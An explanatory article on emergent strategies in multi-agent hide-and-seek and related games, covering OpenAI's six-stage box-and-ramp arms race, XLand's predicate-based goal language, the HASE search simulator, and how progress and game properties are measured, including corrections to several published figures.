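# Emergent strategies in hide-and-seek and similar competitive games, and how they are measured

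## Hide-and-seek as a contest between learning agents

In artificial intelligence research, hide-and-seek is a simulated game that computer-controlled players learn by playing against one another, often many millions of times. Researchers use it, along with tag, sumo wrestling and other simple contests, to study how competition can produce complicated behaviour that nobody programmed. The best-known example is *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which researchers at the AI company OpenAI placed teams of hiders and seekers in a play area with fixed walls, movable boxes and two ramps.

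Early in training, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had begun to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. After another 75 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a ramp to the shelter and jump in over the top. Neither side earned points directly for moving boxes or ramps. Points depended on whether a seeker could see a hider, with a penalty for straying too far from the play area.

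### Agents, policies and rewards

Each player is an *agent*, a program that observes the game and acts in it. Its *policy* is the rule that turns its observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (1.6 million in OpenAI's standard hide-and-seek model). A *reward* is the number an agent receives at each step of play, and an *episode* is one complete game. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which the agent plays and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that choices that led to more reward become more likely.

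Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard formal version of such a contest. At each time step, an agent receives an observation and draws an action from its policy. The simulator then moves to a new state, which depends on the combined actions of all the agents, and each agent receives its own reward. Training aims to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the agent's reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The reward a policy earns therefore depends on the other players' policies. For example, hiders gain little from a shelter if the seekers can climb into it.

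An episode of OpenAI's game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. A hider's total lies between −144 and +144, before penalties and discounting. Hiding inside an elaborate fort earns no more per step than standing out of sight behind a wall.

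The agents also see only part of the game, a condition known as *partial observation*. Each agent's policy receives no information about objects or players that are behind an obstacle or outside a 135-degree cone in front of the agent. During training, a second network receives the full state and estimates future reward, but it is not used to choose actions.

Games differ in how the players' rewards are related. In a zero-sum game, the purely competitive case, the payoffs always add up to zero, so a gain for one player is a loss for the other. In a fully cooperative game, all the agents can share a single reward. Hide-and-seek combines competition and cooperation. The two teams have opposite rewards, but the hiders share theirs, so one careless hider lowers the whole team's reward. Hiders building a shelter often divide the work, each fetching its own box.

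### Self-play and the autocurriculum

A learning agent needs good opponents. Someone has to find or build a fixed expert, and once the agent can beat it, there is little left to learn from it. In *self-play*, the agent instead plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. Programs for checkers and backgammon used this method decades ago, and programs for Go and chess later used it to reach superhuman strength. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, all the agents share one set of policy parameters, but each acts on its own observations. As the policy improves, the opponents improve too, which keeps the games at roughly the right level of difficulty.

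If the seekers' policy s is held fixed, the hiders face an ordinary learning problem. Its solution is what game theorists call the *best response*, the hiding policy h that maximises the hiders' expected reward u(h, s). Suppose the hiders get close to it by walling themselves in. The seekers now earn very little by running around and looking, but a lot by getting over a wall, so training reinforces whatever gets them over. That changes s, and the hiders' best response changes with it, because a fort with a loose ramp nearby is no longer safe. The function u stays the same throughout, but each side's solution creates a new problem for the other.

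Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, named such a series an *autocurriculum*. In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a researcher arranges to help a program learn, but here the learners generate the sequence themselves. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Go. A player with no opponent who wants to surround as much of the board as possible should place stones along the edge, and has nothing more to learn after discovering this. With a second player whose stones get in the way, the game has occupied people for millennia. Leibo and colleagues also argue that an agent does not need a bonus for curiosity to try new things if its old behaviour keeps losing its value.

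In 1979 the biologists Dawkins and Krebs described, in *Arms races between and within species*, how an adaptation in predators can change the selection pressure on prey, how the prey's counter-adaptation can then change the pressure on predators, and how this may escalate out of control. Karl Sims simulated a version of this in 1994 with virtual creatures whose bodies and control systems both evolved. The creatures competed in pairs for a cube. Some lineages evolved ways to reach it, while others evolved ways to push the opponent aside or cover the cube. In some runs the lead changed many times, while in others one lineage stayed ahead and the other never evolved a lasting counter-strategy.

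So the argument does not guarantee that the problems get harder, or even that they stay new. Leibo and colleagues point out that in a game like rock-paper-scissors, each player can keep adapting forever while the same few challenges recur. In games with few strategies, they expect play to approach a *Nash equilibrium*, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and at that point new problems stop appearing. Baker and colleagues concede that their game has a bounded set of strategies and probably will not go beyond the six they found.

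Self-play is especially prone to cycling through the same strategies, because a policy can forget how to beat its own earlier versions. The usual remedy is to keep old versions as opponents. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tested this with a language model that wrote programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Each round produced a new program optimised to beat champions from earlier rounds. Using up to ten past champions as opponents, instead of only the latest, led to 77% fewer cycles in which program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

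But an agent learns little from beating old opponents that are much weaker. In the card game studied in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), training against the current policy did better than training against a pool of saved versions, by one to three percentage points with one learning algorithm and four to six with another. The training runs were short, and according to the paper, a more varied pool might do better over longer ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a compromise, which is to choose past opponents with a probability that depends on how often the agent beats them. How many old opponents are worth keeping seems to depend on the game and the length of training.

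The same loop now appears in the training of language models, where one model poses problems near the limit of what another can solve and both learn from the result. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of this work, reports that such systems collapse unless they control what enters the training data and keep the reward tied to reality. The reward is more reliable in hide-and-seek because the simulator computes who can see whom.

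### What counts as an emergent strategy

An *emergent strategy* is a recurring way of playing that nobody programmed or directly rewarded. A lucky accident that happens once doesn't count. OpenAI's designers did supply boxes, ramps, and actions for grabbing and locking objects, but the agents learned through training which combination makes a fort.

Descriptions of such strategies often conflate three claims that need different evidence. One is that the behaviour itself earned no reward, which can be checked by reading the reward function. This is true of the forts and ramps. They were still rewarded indirectly, because hiders in a fort are harder to see, and without that indirect reward reinforcement learning would not have favoured them.

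Another claim is that the designers did not expect the behaviour. Baker and colleagues write that they had believed the hiders' defence against ramps would be the last stage, and that two further strategies surprised them. Forts and ramp use were part of what they expected, so neither is a good example of unexpected behaviour.

Designers may also not have known that the behaviour was possible, which is a stronger claim than that it surprised them. A chess player can be surprised by a sacrifice while knowing that the rules allow it. OpenAI made the stronger claim when it announced the hide-and-seek study, describing strategies that "we did not know our environment supported". The designers did not fully know what their own simulator allowed, and finding out requires examining the simulated physics.

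Some researchers make surprise part of the definition of emergence. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed that a system shows emergence when its designer specifies simple local interactions, an observer describes its overall behaviour in quite different terms, and the link between the two is not obvious to that observer. A wall-following robot fails this test if its two programmed behaviours are seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, since anyone could work out the result. They argue that the flocking of simulated birds was emergent when it first appeared in 1987 but arguably no longer is, because the technique has become familiar, even though the birds still follow the same three rules. Since the test's result depends on what observers already know, it seems better to record surprise as a separate fact about them. For this, Ronald and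 colleagues mention the useful precaution of writing down one's expectations before running the system.

### Why reward does not show progress

For an agent alone in a fixed environment, more reward means better play. In a contest, reward depends on how an agent performs against opponents who are also changing, so reward alone is not enough to tell whether the agent is improving. If the hiders' average reward stays at zero for 50 million games, both teams may have improved at the same pace, or both may have stopped learning. They may also be repeatedly dropping and rediscovering the same strategies.

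Reward can fall while a team is learning a new strategy. In OpenAI's study, the hiders' last counter-strategy was to lock every box before building a shelter, and their reward kept falling after they discovered it. Baker and colleagues think this was probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

Biologists call a similar pattern the Red Queen hypothesis, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) summarises the hypothesis: species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, yet their fitness does not change on average.

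Sometimes the scoring alone produces the flat line. In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* (1994), Reynolds evolved programs that steered simulated vehicles in two-player games of tag, and scored each program by the share of time it was not "it". One of the two players is always "it", so their scores add up to 100%, and a population that plays only against itself must average 50% however well its programs play.

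Reynolds could still measure progress because the vehicles were so simple that the best strategy was known. The pursuer should turn straight towards the evader, and the evader should turn straight away from the pursuer. In one run, a player using this optimal strategy avoided being "it" 93% of the time against the initial population. After 22,000 new programs, this fell to about 60%, and it later drifted between 55% and 60%. One of the best programs at the end of the run scored 49.3% over 100 games against the optimal player, practically a draw.

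In Core War, the programs in a battle also divide a fixed total of points. Kumar and colleagues had no optimal player to compare against, so they used 317 human-written programs as an outside standard. The share of unseen human programs that an evolved program could beat or tie rose over the rounds. Victories over past champions cannot provide this kind of evidence, because an agent may become very good against its own lineage and still lose badly to unfamiliar opponents.

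Ratings such as Elo, which rank players from the outcomes of their games, can show that a new hide-and-seek policy is stronger than an old one. Baker and colleagues note that these ratings do not show whether the new policy wins through a new strategy or by executing an existing one better.

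## Defining a game by who sees whom and where things are

To recognise a new strategy, researchers need to know exactly what the rules reward and what each agent can observe and do. OpenAI's researchers wrote these rules by hand for a single game. Two years later, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead created a small formal language for stating what each player should achieve in its XLand simulator. Hide-and-seek takes two short lines in this language.

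### OpenAI's fixed rules

In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, after the preparation phase, hiders earn +1 at each step if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise. Seekers earn the opposite. Any agent that leaves an 18-metre square also receives −10.

With two agents on each team, the score depends on whether the seeker sees the hider in each of the four seeker-hider pairings. The hiders score only if no seeker sees any hider, so one sighting is enough for the seekers. A seeker therefore gains nothing by finding a second hider while a teammate has the first in view.

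The policy receives the positions and velocities of the other agents and objects in view, and the sizes of the boxes, as numbers rather than as an image. It also receives readings from thirty range sensors, spaced evenly around the agent, which measure the distance to the nearest surface in each direction, so the agent can detect a wall behind it.

Agents move by pushing themselves along two horizontal axes and turning. A grab action attaches an agent to the closest object in front of it until it lets go. A lock action fixes an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it. Without this restriction, seekers could unlock a shelter and pull it apart. The preparation phase gives the hiders the first chance to lock whatever they can reach.

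Changing such a game requires changing its program. Baker and colleagues did this to make a few variants, including one with a single room in a quadrant of the play area and one with food.

### XLand's predicates

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, wanted agents that could play games they had never trained on. They needed a way to generate games automatically and to tell an agent what each one required. Their basic unit is the *predicate*, a statement about the current state of the simulation that is either true or false, written as a function φ that takes the state s and returns 1 or 0.

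XLand has four relations from which to build predicates:

- near(a, b) is true if the surfaces of a and b are at most about a metre apart. A player is 1.65 metres tall.
- see(a, b) is true for a player a if b appears in a's field of view. If a is an object, it is true when nothing blocks the straight line between the centres of a and b.
- on(a, b) is true if the player or object a touches the top of a floor of colour b.
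- hold(a, b) is true if player a is holding object b.

Each predicate also has a negation, written with "not". The objects are cubes, spheres and pyramids in black, purple or yellow. Players appear as "me" and "opponent", where "opponent" means any other player (a *co-player*), even one with the same goal.

Between players, seeing is directional. A seeker standing behind a hider sees the hider while the hider does not see the seeker.

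Stooke and colleagues list 212 predicates: 18 about holding, 54 about being near, 74 about seeing and 66 about standing or lying on a floor. They write that there are five floor colours, but the list contains six, and only six gives a total of 212. The list has no predicate for two players being near each other, but one of their hand-written games achieves something like tag without one. The players carry a gadget that removes whoever it hits from the world for three seconds, and an agent earns reward whenever a co-player is touching none of the floors.

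### Goals and rewards

A *goal* is the combination of predicates that must hold for a player to earn reward. Stooke and colleagues write every goal as a list of options joined by "or", where each option is a list of predicates joined by "and". Logicians call this *disjunctive normal form*, and it can express any combination of "and", "or" and "not". One of their examples has two options:

- hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow sphere
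- be near a yellow sphere and see an opponent who is not holding it

If φᵢⱼ is the j-th predicate of option i, the reward in state s is

r(s) = maxᵢ [ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s) ]

The minimum equals 1 only if every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum equals 1 if at least one option is satisfied. Suppose the player is empty-handed, close to the yellow sphere, and looking at an opponent who is also empty-handed. The first option gives min(0, 1) = 0 and the second gives min(1, 1, 1) = 1, so the reward is 1. Satisfying both options at once would earn the same reward.

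Two-player hide-and-seek needs only one predicate for each player:

- Seeker: see(me, opponent)
- Hider: not(see(opponent, me))

The seeker is "me" in the first goal and "opponent" in the second, so both goals depend on whether the seeker sees the hider, and exactly one player earns reward at each step. The hider gains nothing by looking away from the seeker, because neither goal depends on what the hider sees. XLand's rewards here are 1 and 0, while OpenAI's are +1 and −1. This difference doesn't affect which policy is best, because OpenAI's reward is 2r − 1, where r is XLand's reward, and every game has the same length.

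Other games need longer goals. In capture the cube, a simplified capture the flag, two players compete to keep a cube on their own floor:

- Blue: on(black cube, blue floor) and not(on(black cube, red floor))
- Red: on(black cube, red floor) and not(on(black cube, blue floor))

The negations matter if the cube straddles the boundary between the two floors, in which case neither player scores.

In XLand's version of rock-paper-scissors, both players have the same goal, with three options:

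- hold the yellow sphere while the opponent holds neither yellow nor purple
- hold the purple sphere while the opponent holds neither purple nor black
- hold the black sphere while the opponent holds neither black nor yellow

Purple beats yellow, black beats purple, and yellow beats black. Any sphere also scores against an opponent with empty hands. Unlike in the hand game of rock-paper-scissors, players can watch each other and change their choice during play. A player who sees the opponent carrying yellow should fetch purple, which gives the opponent a reason to fetch black. Players can therefore cycle through strategies within a two-minute game, a problem that can also occur in self-play over months of training.

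### From a game to a task

What a player should do also depends on the surroundings and on the other players. In XLand, a *world* is the complete starting layout: the terrain, the positions of objects and players, and the gadget each player carries. One gadget freezes an object for five seconds. The other is the tagging gadget, which works on objects as well as players and returns whatever it removes to its starting place. A *game* is a list of goals, one for each player. A *task* combines a world w, the goals g₁ to gₙ of its n players, and the policies π₂ to πₙ of the co-players:

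x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ))

Player 1 is the agent under study. Because a task fixes the co-players' policies, player 1 faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

An XLand agent receives a small colour image of what is in front of it, readings about its movement and any object it is holding, and a description of its own goal. It does not receive its co-players' goals or its own reward. OpenAI's agents had only one game to learn, so their goal could remain implicit in the training. An XLand agent can receive a new goal at the start of a game and has to judge from its observations whether it has achieved that goal.

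The *value* of a policy on a task is the expected number of steps on which it satisfies its goal, with later steps discounted:

V = E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ⁹⁰⁰r₉₀₀]

E is the average over chance events, and the 900 steps take two minutes of real time. Stooke and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead, or about 13 seconds, counts for roughly 37% of an immediate one. Reaching the goal early and staying there is therefore worth much more than reaching it late.

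A player's best strategy depends heavily on the world and the co-player. For example, two players might share the goal "hold a purple sphere or hold a yellow sphere". In an open room, each player should go to the nearest sphere. If the only visible sphere is on a higher floor, the player may have to move another object to reach it. If the co-player picks up the purple sphere and runs off, the player should take the yellow one. If the co-player tags everyone it sees, the best plan may be to stay out of sight.

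In that last case, hiding is useful even though neither goal is defined in terms of seeing. Whether hiding helps depends on who else is playing and where the walls are.

### Counting how the players' goals interact

Some XLand games are contests and others are joint projects. Stooke and colleagues measure the difference by counting *predicate states*, the possible combinations of true and false for the predicates in a game. They define four properties:

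- *Exploration difficulty* is the share of predicate states in which no player earns reward.
- *Cooperativeness* is the share of the remaining states, those in which at least one player earns reward, in which every player does.
- *Competitiveness* is the share of those same remaining states in which some players earn reward and others do not. It always equals 1 minus the cooperativeness.
- *Balance* is the highest cooperativeness obtainable by recolouring the objects in the goals.

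The simplest example is a navigation game. Player 1's goal is to hold the yellow sphere, and player 2's is to be near the yellow pyramid. Each goal is a predicate that can be true or false, which makes four states. Nobody earns reward in the one state where both are false, so the exploration difficulty is 1/4. Of the other three states, two reward only one player and one rewards both, so competitiveness is 2/3 and cooperativeness is 1/3.

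A competitiveness of 2/3 seems high for two players with no reason to get in each other's way. But the measure records how often their rewards differ, not whether one player's success harms the other, and rewards often differ when two players pursue unrelated goals.

Hide-and-seek has one predicate, whether the seeker sees the hider, and so two states. The seeker earns reward if it sees the hider, and otherwise the hider does. The exploration difficulty is 0 because some player always earns reward, and the competitiveness is 1 because both never do at once. An exploration difficulty of 0 does not make the game easy for either player. The seeker's goal alone fails in one of the two states, so its difficulty is 1/2. Stooke and colleagues treat a game as trivial for an agent only if the agent's own goal is always or never satisfied, because then every policy is equally good.

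The same count works for the other examples, and the table compares the results with the difficulties that Stooke and colleagues report. In the cooperation game, both players want the yellow pyramid near the yellow sphere. The row for rock-paper-scissors assumes that each player can hold at most one sphere.

| Game | Predicate states | Nobody earns reward | One player does | Both do | Difficulty, counted | Difficulty, printed | Competitiveness |
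|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Cooperation | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Hide-and-seek | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Capture the cube | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 16 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The printed difficulty of 1/4 for capture the cube appears to be a mistake. The cube can be on neither floor, only on blue, only on red, or on both, and nobody earns reward when it is on neither or both. Two of the four cases therefore give no reward, which makes the difficulty 1/2. If the cube can't touch both floors at once, the difficulty would be 1/3.

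The printed difficulty of rock-paper-scissors depends on how many spheres a player can hold at once. If each player holds one of three spheres or nothing, there are 4 × 4 = 16 states. Nobody scores in the three states where both hold the same colour or in the one where both are empty-handed, so the difficulty is 4/16, or 1/4. If a player could hold several spheres at once, there would be 64 states, 26 of them without reward, and the difficulty would be 13/32.

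Balance is supposed to measure whether one player has an easier goal than the other. Holding a purple sphere should be as hard as holding a yellow one, so two goals that differ only in colour should count as evenly matched. The recolouring has to affect the two players' goals differently, because renaming colours throughout a game leaves every count unchanged.

The published balance figures do not follow from this definition. Hide-and-seek has no objects to recolour, so its balance should equal its cooperativeness, which is 0, but Stooke and colleagues give 1/3. The result is 1/3 if the two players may also swap places in one of the goals. The hider's goal then depends on whether the hider sees the seeker, which is separate from whether the seeker sees the hider, and both players earn reward in one of the three states that reward either player. The same swap gives the published balance of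 1 for rock-paper-scissors, and for capture the cube if the floors change colour along with the players. It does not explain the 7/15 published for the navigation game, where the result is still 1/3. The published values probably rest on a wider set of changes than the definition describes, and they are a weaker basis for comparing games than the competitiveness figures.

### A very large space of similar games

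Stooke and colleagues calculate that XLand contains more than 10³⁷ different two-player games if each goal has three options of three predicates, chosen from about 200. Goals that look different can be equivalent. For example, "see a purple sphere or do not see a purple sphere" and "hold a yellow cube or do not hold a yellow cube" are both always satisfied. To get a lower bound that avoids this problem, they count only goals in which no predicate appears twice and assume that each predicate can be made true or false independently of the rest.

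The claim of more than 10³⁷ games holds for the language as built, to the extent that the independence assumption does. The formula treats a predicate and its negation as two items. The published list of 212 predicates leaves negations out, and 200 predicates plus their negations give at least 10⁴⁰ games. If the 200 included negations, the formula would give only between 2 × 10³⁴ and 5 × 10³⁶.

A huge number of games would be of limited use if the games were unrelated, so XLand was designed so that similar goals would produce similar games and one kind of game could change gradually into another. The distance between two goals is the share of predicate states in which one goal gives reward and the other does not. For example, the goal "A and B" is true in a quarter of the states. Adding a third condition, C, makes it true in an eighth, so the distance between the original goal and the new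 one is 1/8.

If an edit changes one player's reward in a share d of the states, the exploration difficulty κ can change by at most d, because no other states are affected. If κ stays the same, the competitiveness changes by at most d/(1 − κ). Stooke and colleagues also plotted how both properties changed across 1,000 edited versions of a single game, made by adding, removing or replacing parts of one goal. Both varied smoothly with distance.

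The published bound for difficulty is slightly too strong because it uses the average distance over all players. Suppose player 1's goal is A and player 2's is "A and B". Changing player 1's goal to "A and B" raises the difficulty from 1/2 to 3/4, an increase of 1/4, but the average distance between the two games is only 1/8. Multiplying the bound by the number of players corrects it, and the conclusion that nearby games have similar difficulty still holds.

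A small change to a goal's wording can be a large change by this measure. Deleting the word "not" from the hider's goal, for example, reverses the hider's reward in every state. Both players then earn reward when the seeker sees the hider, so the competitiveness drops from 1 to 0 and the game becomes fully cooperative. Smoothness is still useful to anyone generating games for a test, because a computer can adjust a goal step by step until the game is as competitive as required.

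### What the goals and counts leave out

XLand's reward depends only on the current state, so a goal can require a player to be on the blue floor, but not to visit the blue floor and then the red one. It also cannot require a seeker to watch a hider for ten seconds in a row, or reward whichever player finds an object first.

Physical objects make up for some of this because the effects of moving them last. A cube that a player has carried to the blue floor keeps producing reward until someone moves it. By contrast, a seeker who turns away from a hider immediately loses the reward for seeing it.

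XLand goals also cannot express parts of OpenAI's game. The preparation phase depends on the clock, and no XLand predicate refers to time. Agents lose 10 points for leaving the play area, but XLand's rewards are always 0 or 1, so a goal can withhold reward but cannot impose a penalty. Neither system's goals describe the physics, and agents can exploit its flaws with strategies that reading the rules would not reveal.

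The counts have a different weakness because they give every predicate state the same weight. Stooke and colleagues note that 1 minus the exploration difficulty is the probability that someone earns reward at a given moment if the predicates are independent and each is true half the time. Real play differs because most objects are not being held most of the time. If each predicate in the navigation game were true only 1% of the time for players moving at random, nobody would earn reward about 98% of the time, compared with 25% under equal weighting. The predicates are also not independent, since a player holding a sphere is usually near it.

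Extreme values are more trustworthy than intermediate ones. In hide-and-seek, exactly one player earns reward in each state, so a difficulty of 0 and a competitiveness of 1 are correct however often each state occurs. But a competitiveness of 2/3 gives little information about how often the players' rewards would actually differ.

The counts also don't depend on the world in which the game is played, so hide-and-seek gets the same values for difficulty and competitiveness in an empty hall, where the hider has almost no chance, as in a maze full of hiding places. Researchers can reasonably use these properties to make sure a collection includes competitive, cooperative and mixed games, but they would need to watch agents play to find out how hard the games are.

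### Search with partial information

Some recent work starts from what each agent can observe and treats hide-and-seek as a search with incomplete information. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) presents HASE, a fast simulator for tasks such as search and rescue. Up to 20 searchers, travelling on foot, by boat or by air, look for any number of hidden people, who may stay still, move at random or evade the searchers.

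Flavin and Sen state the problem as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' actions, and "decentralised" means each agent chooses its actions from its own observations. In HASE, the state covers the map, the positions of searchers and hidden people, and details such as battery life. The actions cover moving and choosing a teammate to share information with by radio. The definition also includes an observation function, which determines what each agent observes in each state.

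The observation function determines who sees whom. It calculates each searcher's line of sight from the true state, including altitude, so a searcher on foot can see further from a hill. In OpenAI's and XLand's hide-and-seek, by contrast, sight determines the agents' rewards as well as what they observe.

Searchers in HASE earn reward for exploring new parts of the map and locating hidden people, and earn a further reward for a rescue. The exploration reward depends on history, since the same tile should not earn reward twice. The simulator therefore marks each tile a searcher has seen and keeps the mark for the rest of the episode, which makes the record of the past part of the current state. XLand could reward a sequence of events in a similar way, but its designers would have to decide in advance which events to record.

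HASE also makes explicit how much information the learning algorithm receives, which is easy to miss in other studies. Researchers can give each agent its own view, give all the agents a pooled view, or provide no observations. In each case they can add the true state or withhold it, which makes six modes. OpenAI's method corresponds to giving each agent its own view and, during training, adding the true state for the network that estimates future reward.

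The formal definition contains one reward function, which suits a team of cooperating searchers. Hiders that learn to evade them would need their own reward function. The simulator supports this kind of contest, but Flavin and Sen tested the simulator by training cooperative policies with three standard learning algorithms. Their results therefore do not show whether it would produce an arms race like OpenAI's.

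Trying it would at least take little computing time. On a 16-core desktop processor, the simulator ran about 34 million steps per second with one agent and 3 million with ten. The paper's abstract gives 7 million for ten agents, but that figure matches the detailed results for five. In training runs of 400 to 2,400 seconds, the simulation took only about 10 seconds, and the learning algorithms took nearly all the rest.

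## The six strategies and counter-strategies in OpenAI's study

Which strategies agents find in hide-and-seek, and in what order, depends on how they learn and the layouts they practise in, as well as the rules. In OpenAI's study, changing one part of the training was enough to keep the agents from progressing beyond ramp use, and removing the walls could stop their progress even earlier.

### How the agents learned

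Baker and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The agents first play many games with the current policy. For each action they took, the algorithm then estimates the *advantage* A, which is how much better the game went after that action than the agent could have expected beforehand. Finally, it adjusts the policy to increase

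L = E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A ) ]

Here E is the average over the recorded actions, and ρ is an action's new probability divided by its probability when the agents played the games. The clip function limits ρ to between 0.8 and 1.2. For example, suppose a hider had a 10% chance of locking a box, locked it, and did better than expected. Raising that probability increases L until the probability reaches 12%, after which L stays the same. The limit keeps a few lucky games from changing the policy drastically.

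The expected result comes from the value estimator, the network that receives the full state of the game during training. Suppose a hider is behind a wall while a seeker it cannot see comes round the corner. The estimator has the seeker's position, so it predicts the loss in advance. If it had only the hider's view, it would predict that the hider would stay out of sight, and the algorithm would wrongly attribute the sudden loss to the hider's latest action.

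The discount factor is 0.998, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 82% of an immediate one, compared with 37% in XLand. The high discount factor suits hide-and-seek, where the hiders work for 96 steps before anyone scores.

The policy network turns each box, ramp or player in view into a list of 128 numbers, using the same conversion for every box. It then applies *attention*, an operation that relates each object to the others, and averages the results. Averaging works for any number of objects in any order, so the same policy can play with three boxes or nine. The network also has a memory that carries information from step to step, so a hider can in principle keep track of a ramp after turning away from it.

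Hiders and seekers share one policy, so each agent's observations include which team it is on. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own parameters instead, all six stages still appeared, but training took more games.

### From running away to locking everything

Each game in the main study has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and a random arrangement of walls and rooms. At first, the hiders run away or hide behind nearby objects, and the seekers chase them. Running works only while the seekers are bad at chasing, because the whole team loses a point if even one hider is seen. As the seekers improve, the hiders benefit more from physically keeping them out.

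After about 25 million games, the hiders use the preparation phase to build forts of locked boxes. The boxes must be locked because a seeker could drag a loose one away. Unlike an ordinary hiding place, a fort still works when the seekers know where the hiders are. Once it is closed, the hiders can collect the full reward without moving, and chasing well no longer helps the seekers.

The seekers need another 75 million games to learn to use a ramp to climb into the hiders' fort. Trial and error is slow here because the earlier steps bring no reward on their own. A seeker that has dragged a ramp halfway to a fort scores the same −1 per step as one that stands still. Once the seekers can get in with a ramp, the hiders have to deal with the ramps as well as build a fort.

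Within about 10 million games, the hiders learn to defend themselves by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area, locking them there, and building the fort well away from them. The short delay makes sense because they can already move and lock boxes and only have to do the same to ramps. But the extra work uses up preparation time.

Only the hiders can unlock a ramp they have locked, but seekers can still climb it. After about 380 million games in total, seekers learn to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp to get on top of the box, ride the box to the fort while holding on to it, and jump inside. Baker and colleagues call this *box surfing*. It is possible because of an oversight in the simulator that lets agents push themselves along even when they are not standing on the ground.

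Box surfing makes every unlocked box a threat to the hiders, so they lock all the boxes and ramps during the preparation phase and shelter in a fort as before. If they finish locking in time, the seekers cannot move any box or ramp.

These intervals add up to about 110 million games before ramp defence appears. Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues report that their standard model took 132.3 million games to reach it, or 31.7 billion simulation steps over 34 hours, so the start of a stage is evidently hard to date precisely. At the same speed, box surfing would appear after about four days of training.

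### How the hiders divide the work

Baker and colleagues counted the boxes that hider teams of different sizes locked during the preparation phase while defending against box surfing. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

They take this as evidence that larger teams divide the labour. But the gains are small relative to team size, since each member of a three-hider team locks, on average, less than half as many boxes as a hider working alone (1.36 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.45). This may be partly because small teams can already lock most of the boxes in some games, leaving little for a third hider to do. The percentages would also fit hiders that never coordinate and happen to grab different boxes.

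Individual games give better evidence of coordination. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler layout, the *quadrant*, which has a room in one corner with one or two doors, plus two boxes and a ramp. Nobody can lock the ramp in this layout, so the hiders defend against it by pulling it into the room and blocking the doors behind them. In one game, one hider fetched the ramp while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate. Coordination is a more natural explanation here, because passing a box is useful only if the teammate uses it.

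### What the progression depends on

Training depended heavily on *batch size*, the amount of recorded play behind each adjustment of the policy. The standard batch was 64,000 chunks of ten steps each. Halving it to 32,000 barely changed the number of games needed to reach ramp defence. Baker and colleagues write that training "never converged" at 16,000 and 8,000. OpenAI's announcement of the study is more careful, saying only that these runs did not reach ramp defence in the number of games allotted to them, so longer runs might have reached it.

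A network with 0.5 million parameters needed 2.2 times as many games to train as one with 5.8 million, according to the news site VentureBeat.

Baker and colleagues gave the value estimator access to the full game state during training. When they restricted it to what each agent could observe, agents trained with the same computing budget never got past ramp use. The agents had equally limited views while playing in both versions, so the difference came entirely from how well the algorithm judged their actions. Replacing attention with simple averaging had a milder effect. The agents needed more games to reach ramp defence, but slightly less time, because attention takes more computation per game.

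Baker and colleagues also varied how much the games differed from one another, keeping the batch size constant:

| Players per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
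| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

OpenAI's researchers conclude that randomness helps new strategies emerge, even though the agents then have more kinds of game to learn. The table supports a narrower conclusion. With random walls in place, fixing the team size, the number of boxes and their shapes did not reduce the number of stages the agents reached. That number fell only when the walls were removed, which changes the game as well as making it less varied. Without walls, hiders have nothing to build against and need more boxes to close a fort. The effect of team size in the games without walls is also hard to interpret, because allowing up to three hiders instead of one adds variety but also gives the team more agents to do the work.

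Fixed walls would be a clearer test of the effect of variety than no walls. The quadrant comes close, since only the doors in its inner walls move, and agents there went through four of the six stages. But a seeker needs a ramp to get onto a box, and in the quadrant the hiders' last defence is to take the only ramp indoors. The other two stages may therefore be missing more because of the objects available than because of a lack of variety.

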